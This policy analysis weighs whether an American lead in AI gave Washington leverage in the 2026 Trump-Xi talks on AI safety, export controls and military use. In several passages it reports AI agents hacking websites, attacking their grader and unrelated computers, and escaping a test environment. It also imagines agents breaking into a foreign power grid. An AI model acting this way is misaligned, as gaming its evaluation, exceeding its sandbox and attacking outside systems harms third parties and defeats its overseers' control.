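American laboratories could reach the top of the range only if they also kept their best algorithms secret for some time. Anthropic's measures against distillation would help a little, since a model's answers reveal something about how its developers trained it. But none of Anthropic's three requests addresses the more direct ways algorithms leak, such as through spies, stolen research files or employees who change jobs.

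## Whether a US lead helped talks with Beijing, May to November 2026

Anthropic argued in May that the US would get more out of talks with China if it were well ahead in AI. The American lead does not seem to have grown in 2026, so the year's talks mostly show what Washington could get with a lead of several months. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. Each meeting produced something new on AI, but nothing that would clearly make either country build or release its models differently.

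| Meeting | US measures on Chinese AI shortly before | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 14 and 15 May | White House accusation of distillation, but also permission for about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 | A plan to start talks |
| Washington, 24 September | Official advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation | A regular dialogue and a planned channel for reporting incidents |
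| Shenzhen, 19 November | Rule against Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent |

### From the May protocol to the September summit

In May, Bessent described a protocol that would keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Beijing soon confirmed that talks would begin, after what a column in Jewish World Review called a two-year halt in official contact on AI safety. Little then happened in public until September, when Reuters' sources said the two governments planned to discuss the risks of frontier models mid-month, according to *A 'guerra fria da IA'* ("The AI cold war", 2026) in Brazil's Exame.

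The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, described this session as a follow-up to the Beijing summit and expected Bessent to lead the American side, but mentioned a report that denied the plan. The center wanted the delegations to discuss how AI systems might escape human control and how both countries could slow development.

Xi came to Washington the following week. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would set up a channel for incidents. The White House promised the "next exchange" by November, which implies that the dialogue had already begun.

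The White House also announced that both leaders would now call AI "super intelligence", because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that China's foreign ministry kept "AI" in its own summary. A Chinese statement quoted by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan respected the American wording but did not adopt it. The name matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on one government's account of what both agreed.

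Bessent's protocol was no longer in the announcements by then. He kept part of the idea in his plans for November, when he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release. This was a more modest aim than his May proposal to spread American practices around the world, and Beijing could accept it without conceding that the US sets the rules.

### A safety channel or a missed chance?

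CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that analysts saw no major breakthrough at the summit but valued its working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. Four days later, Prescott warned in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that people might remember the summit as a "fatal blunder".

These accounts are compatible. The governments had agreed to create a channel, and Prescott doubted that it would amount to much. He thought it might mean only that Bessent and a Chinese vice premier would answer each other's calls in a crisis. He also cited a WIRED report that Trump had not approved a more formal system and that China had not explicitly signed on.

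The Chinese foreign ministry's summary confirms that Beijing accepted the channel in principle, but Prescott's larger doubt still looked reasonable in November. Bessent outlined plans for the channel on 10 November without saying whether it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

A channel like this could be useful even if it did nothing to slow AI development. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and get into the control system of a Chinese power grid. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and American officials would need a quick way to explain what had happened. OpenAI had already admitted that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. But Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that a hotline's value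 depends on what counts as an incident and who is at each end. A stolen model and a market crash caused by AI would call for different officials.

Researchers at Fudan University wrote after the Beijing summit that its value lay in sustaining dialogue rather than in immediate breakthroughs. By that standard, September went fairly well. Prescott asked instead whether the two leaders had made a disaster less likely, and he noted that OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models because one had escaped its test environment. His standard is also more useful for testing Anthropic's claim. If the American lead gave Washington leverage, Beijing should have accepted something it would otherwise have refused, and it would probably have agreed to a telephone line anyway.

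Trump did not ask for much more. Two days before the summit, he told the United Nations that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in". Afterwards he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. According to Al Bayan, he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed AI at length, and then that they had not spent much time on it. He also complained that "they", apparently the Chinese, wanted to stop American progress because the US was so far ahead.

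Kyle Chan thought Trump's confidence in the US lead gave him "more leeway" to approve talks. That fits what Trump said, but Trump also treated the lead as a reason to reject limits. Anthropic's claim is mainly about how a lead affects Beijing. In September, the lead's effect on Washington was easier to see. It made Trump more willing to talk but less willing to make concessions.

### What Amodei asked for on 12 September

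Twelve days before the summit, Anthropic's chief executive called for the opposite of Trump's policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He distinguished this "pacing" from a halt to training.

Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had tried to hack the program that graded them and had attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR published its investigation of the incident on 26 August. Amodei therefore had a recent event to respond to, so the date of his essay is no better evidence that he was trying to influence a summit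 than the date of the May paper.

He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they could verify compliance.

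The last step had four levels, ranging from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Amodei thought an agreement on a pause was unlikely.

Amodei still supported much of the May paper's policy. He wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, prevent the theft of models and act against distillation, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

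In May, Anthropic wanted the US to use its lead in AI to shape the rules for the technology, and proposed no limits on American laboratories. By September, Amodei instead saw the lead as time those laboratories could use to work on safety. He warned that if they slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them.

This makes the purpose of the May paper's target, a lead of 12 to 24 months, clearer. Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put China six or seven months behind. On Amodei's reasoning, a lead of that length would cover only about half of the shorter delay, whereas the lead Anthropic wanted by 2028 would cover most or all of it.

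The May paper offered Beijing little reason to make a deal, since American laboratories would keep advancing whatever China did. The essay also added an incentive for Beijing to the case for negotiating from ahead, because a slowdown by the leading country would be worth something to the country behind it. But Amodei did not offer to relax the chip controls in return. In a sequel on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauded the White House for the incident channel and again asked it to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

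The New Indian Express objected that the September essay proposes that the US slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The US could do both if the controls slow China more than pacing slows the US. But China would be hard to persuade, because it would be joining a slowdown designed to leave it further behind.

### Would a slowdown use up the lead?

ChinaTalk's article disputes that every month of American delay shortens the US lead by a month. It estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American ones. If American companies spent another six months testing each new model before release, their Chinese rivals would also wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

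Cutting American laboratories' compute would shorten the US lead, but by less than it might seem. If a leading laboratory's effective compute grows about 25-fold a year, losing half its chips would by itself set it back by less than three months. The full delay would be longer, because the laboratory would also have fewer chips for finding better algorithms.

If the article is right, the US could regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China or building a two-year lead. Prescott similarly suggested that an understanding in which the two countries acted "in parallel" could also reduce the risk. This makes the outcome of the talks less important to American safety policy, though it doesn't refute Anthropic's claim that a lead helps in talks.

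### How Beijing, Trump and others answered

On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to a question about the essay by warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, KPBS reported. The state-run Global Times had called the essay a "Cold War playbook" the day before, arguing that Amodei wanted to use technological barriers and regulatory monopolies to contain China and preserve American dominance. In a separate essay, a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back other countries' innovation.

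The Global Times was right that the essay contains measures to hold China back, as Amodei says openly. Its claim that safety was a disguise for containment is much weaker, because a company that cared only about containing China would have no reason to ask American labs, including itself, to slow down. Still, Beijing had accused the US government of the same thing for years, and the essay gave Chinese officials no reason to think that cooperation would lead to looser controls.

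Trump rejected the slowdown for nearly the opposite reason. On 13 September he said that the US was ahead and had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) contrasted this remark with Amodei's position. The next day Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pass the US. Among Amodei's competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and Elon Musk backed the proposal.

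Amodei and Trump both wanted a long lead, but they disagreed about whether the US should ever give up any of it by slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that it would. Qian met several people in Washington who said that tighter controls would make the US comfortable with slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough, none could give a clear answer. Benchmarks had shown Chinese models behind for a year, yet Americans kept describing China as catching up. Qian attributes this to anxiety, which a longer lead would not necessarily relieve.

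The advice to negotiate from a position of strength has the same problem. Without a stated target, someone who wants to postpone concessions can always say the lead is still too short. Anthropic at least gave a range, but it did not commit to any particular concession once the US reached it.

Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, argued in a letter to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*) that Beijing was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it authoritarian and a "grave danger". He cited a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. He accepted that the case for export controls might be sound, but wanted Amodei to emphasise what both countries stood to lose.

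Beijing did start negotiating less than two weeks later. This is only slight evidence against Falcucci's prediction, because Xi was negotiating with Trump, who had publicly attacked the campaign for a slowdown. The study concerned public opinion, so Falcucci's argument may apply better to democratic governments, which need their voters' support for any deal with China.

### What Bessent brought back from Shenzhen

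Trump and Xi next met on 19 November, for an hour, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department had tightened the chip rules three days earlier, and Huang's resignation from Nvidia was still in the news. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* nevertheless described hand-holding, a brief hug and cheerful opening remarks.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI. He called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The report quotes no agreed text and no Chinese official.

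Bessent's descriptions differ in scope. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions" and a "major military operation". If only major operations count, a drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself might be allowed. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who studies each target or one who approves hundreds by pressing a button.

The agreement is also weak evidence that Beijing gave way, because Xi had already endorsed similar ideas. In November 2024, he and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is broader because it includes conventional operations, but Xi had also said during his September visit that AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

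In May, Bessent had credited the American lead for the planned talks, but he did not credit it for the agreement, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". He still wanted American laboratories to stay ahead, but now as the best defence against cyberattacks using dangerous Chinese models. He was answering a concern that rivalry would undermine the agreement, so he had a reason to keep the two subjects separate.

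### What would count as evidence

If Anthropic is right, Beijing should concede more when it is further behind. Good evidence would be a burdensome commitment that China refused when the gap was small and accepted after it grew, such as letting foreign inspectors check how its laboratories test their models. China made no known commitment of that kind in 2026.

Jeffrey Ding and others hold the opposite view, that chip controls undermine cooperation. It would support this view if Beijing cancelled a session over new controls or withdrew an offer, but nothing like that seems to have happened either. Xi met Trump soon after the distillation advisory and again soon after the data centre rule, and agreed to something each time.

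This is fairly good evidence that new restrictions do not automatically wreck talks. But Beijing gave up little in what it agreed to, and the controls may have ruled out more ambitious agreements. Xi also had reasons unrelated to AI to keep relations calm. The two countries were negotiating lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

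The Institute for Progress agrees with Anthropic that a longer US lead would strengthen Washington's position in negotiations. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose extending the lead for this reason and to gain time for managing risks. They also recommend technology for verifying agreements between governments that distrust each other. Even if leverage persuaded Beijing to sign an agreement, Washington would still need to check that it was complying.

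The New Indian Express explains the difficulty of verification with two Cold War examples. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because nobody could then reliably detect underground tests from a distance. The later SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. Amodei takes SALT as a model for limiting how fast AI improves itself, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The Shenzhen agreement has a similar weakness, since an outsider who sees a drone strike cannot tell whether a person approved it.

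The newspaper also describes a theoretical model of the race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leading country pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. This situation ends when the country behind grows more afraid of catastrophe. Cutting its chip supply does not end it, because the country would move more slowly but still want to overtake. The model is a simplification, and McGuire would reply that a country with no hope of catching up might stop trying. But it suggests that the incidents involving OpenAI's agents could do more for the talks than export controls.

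A very long lead could also make Beijing more reckless. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked how China would react if the US gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wanted. China might bargain, as McGuire expects, or it might steal more technology and skip safety tests. The three meetings cannot show which is more likely, because they were held when Chinese models were only months behind.

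The talks produced more as American restrictions tightened from May to November, but this is weak evidence that the US lead helped. Talks often begin with an agreement to meet and move on to substance later, and AI agents were causing more alarming incidents over the same months. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, less than a month after the data centre rule took effect and too soon for it to have changed the gap between American and Chinese models. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese models fell a year or more behind and Beijing then accepted terms it had refused in 2026. Outsiders could recognise that change only if they knew what the American side had asked for in 2026 and what China had turned down, which the published accounts of the three meetings do not include.
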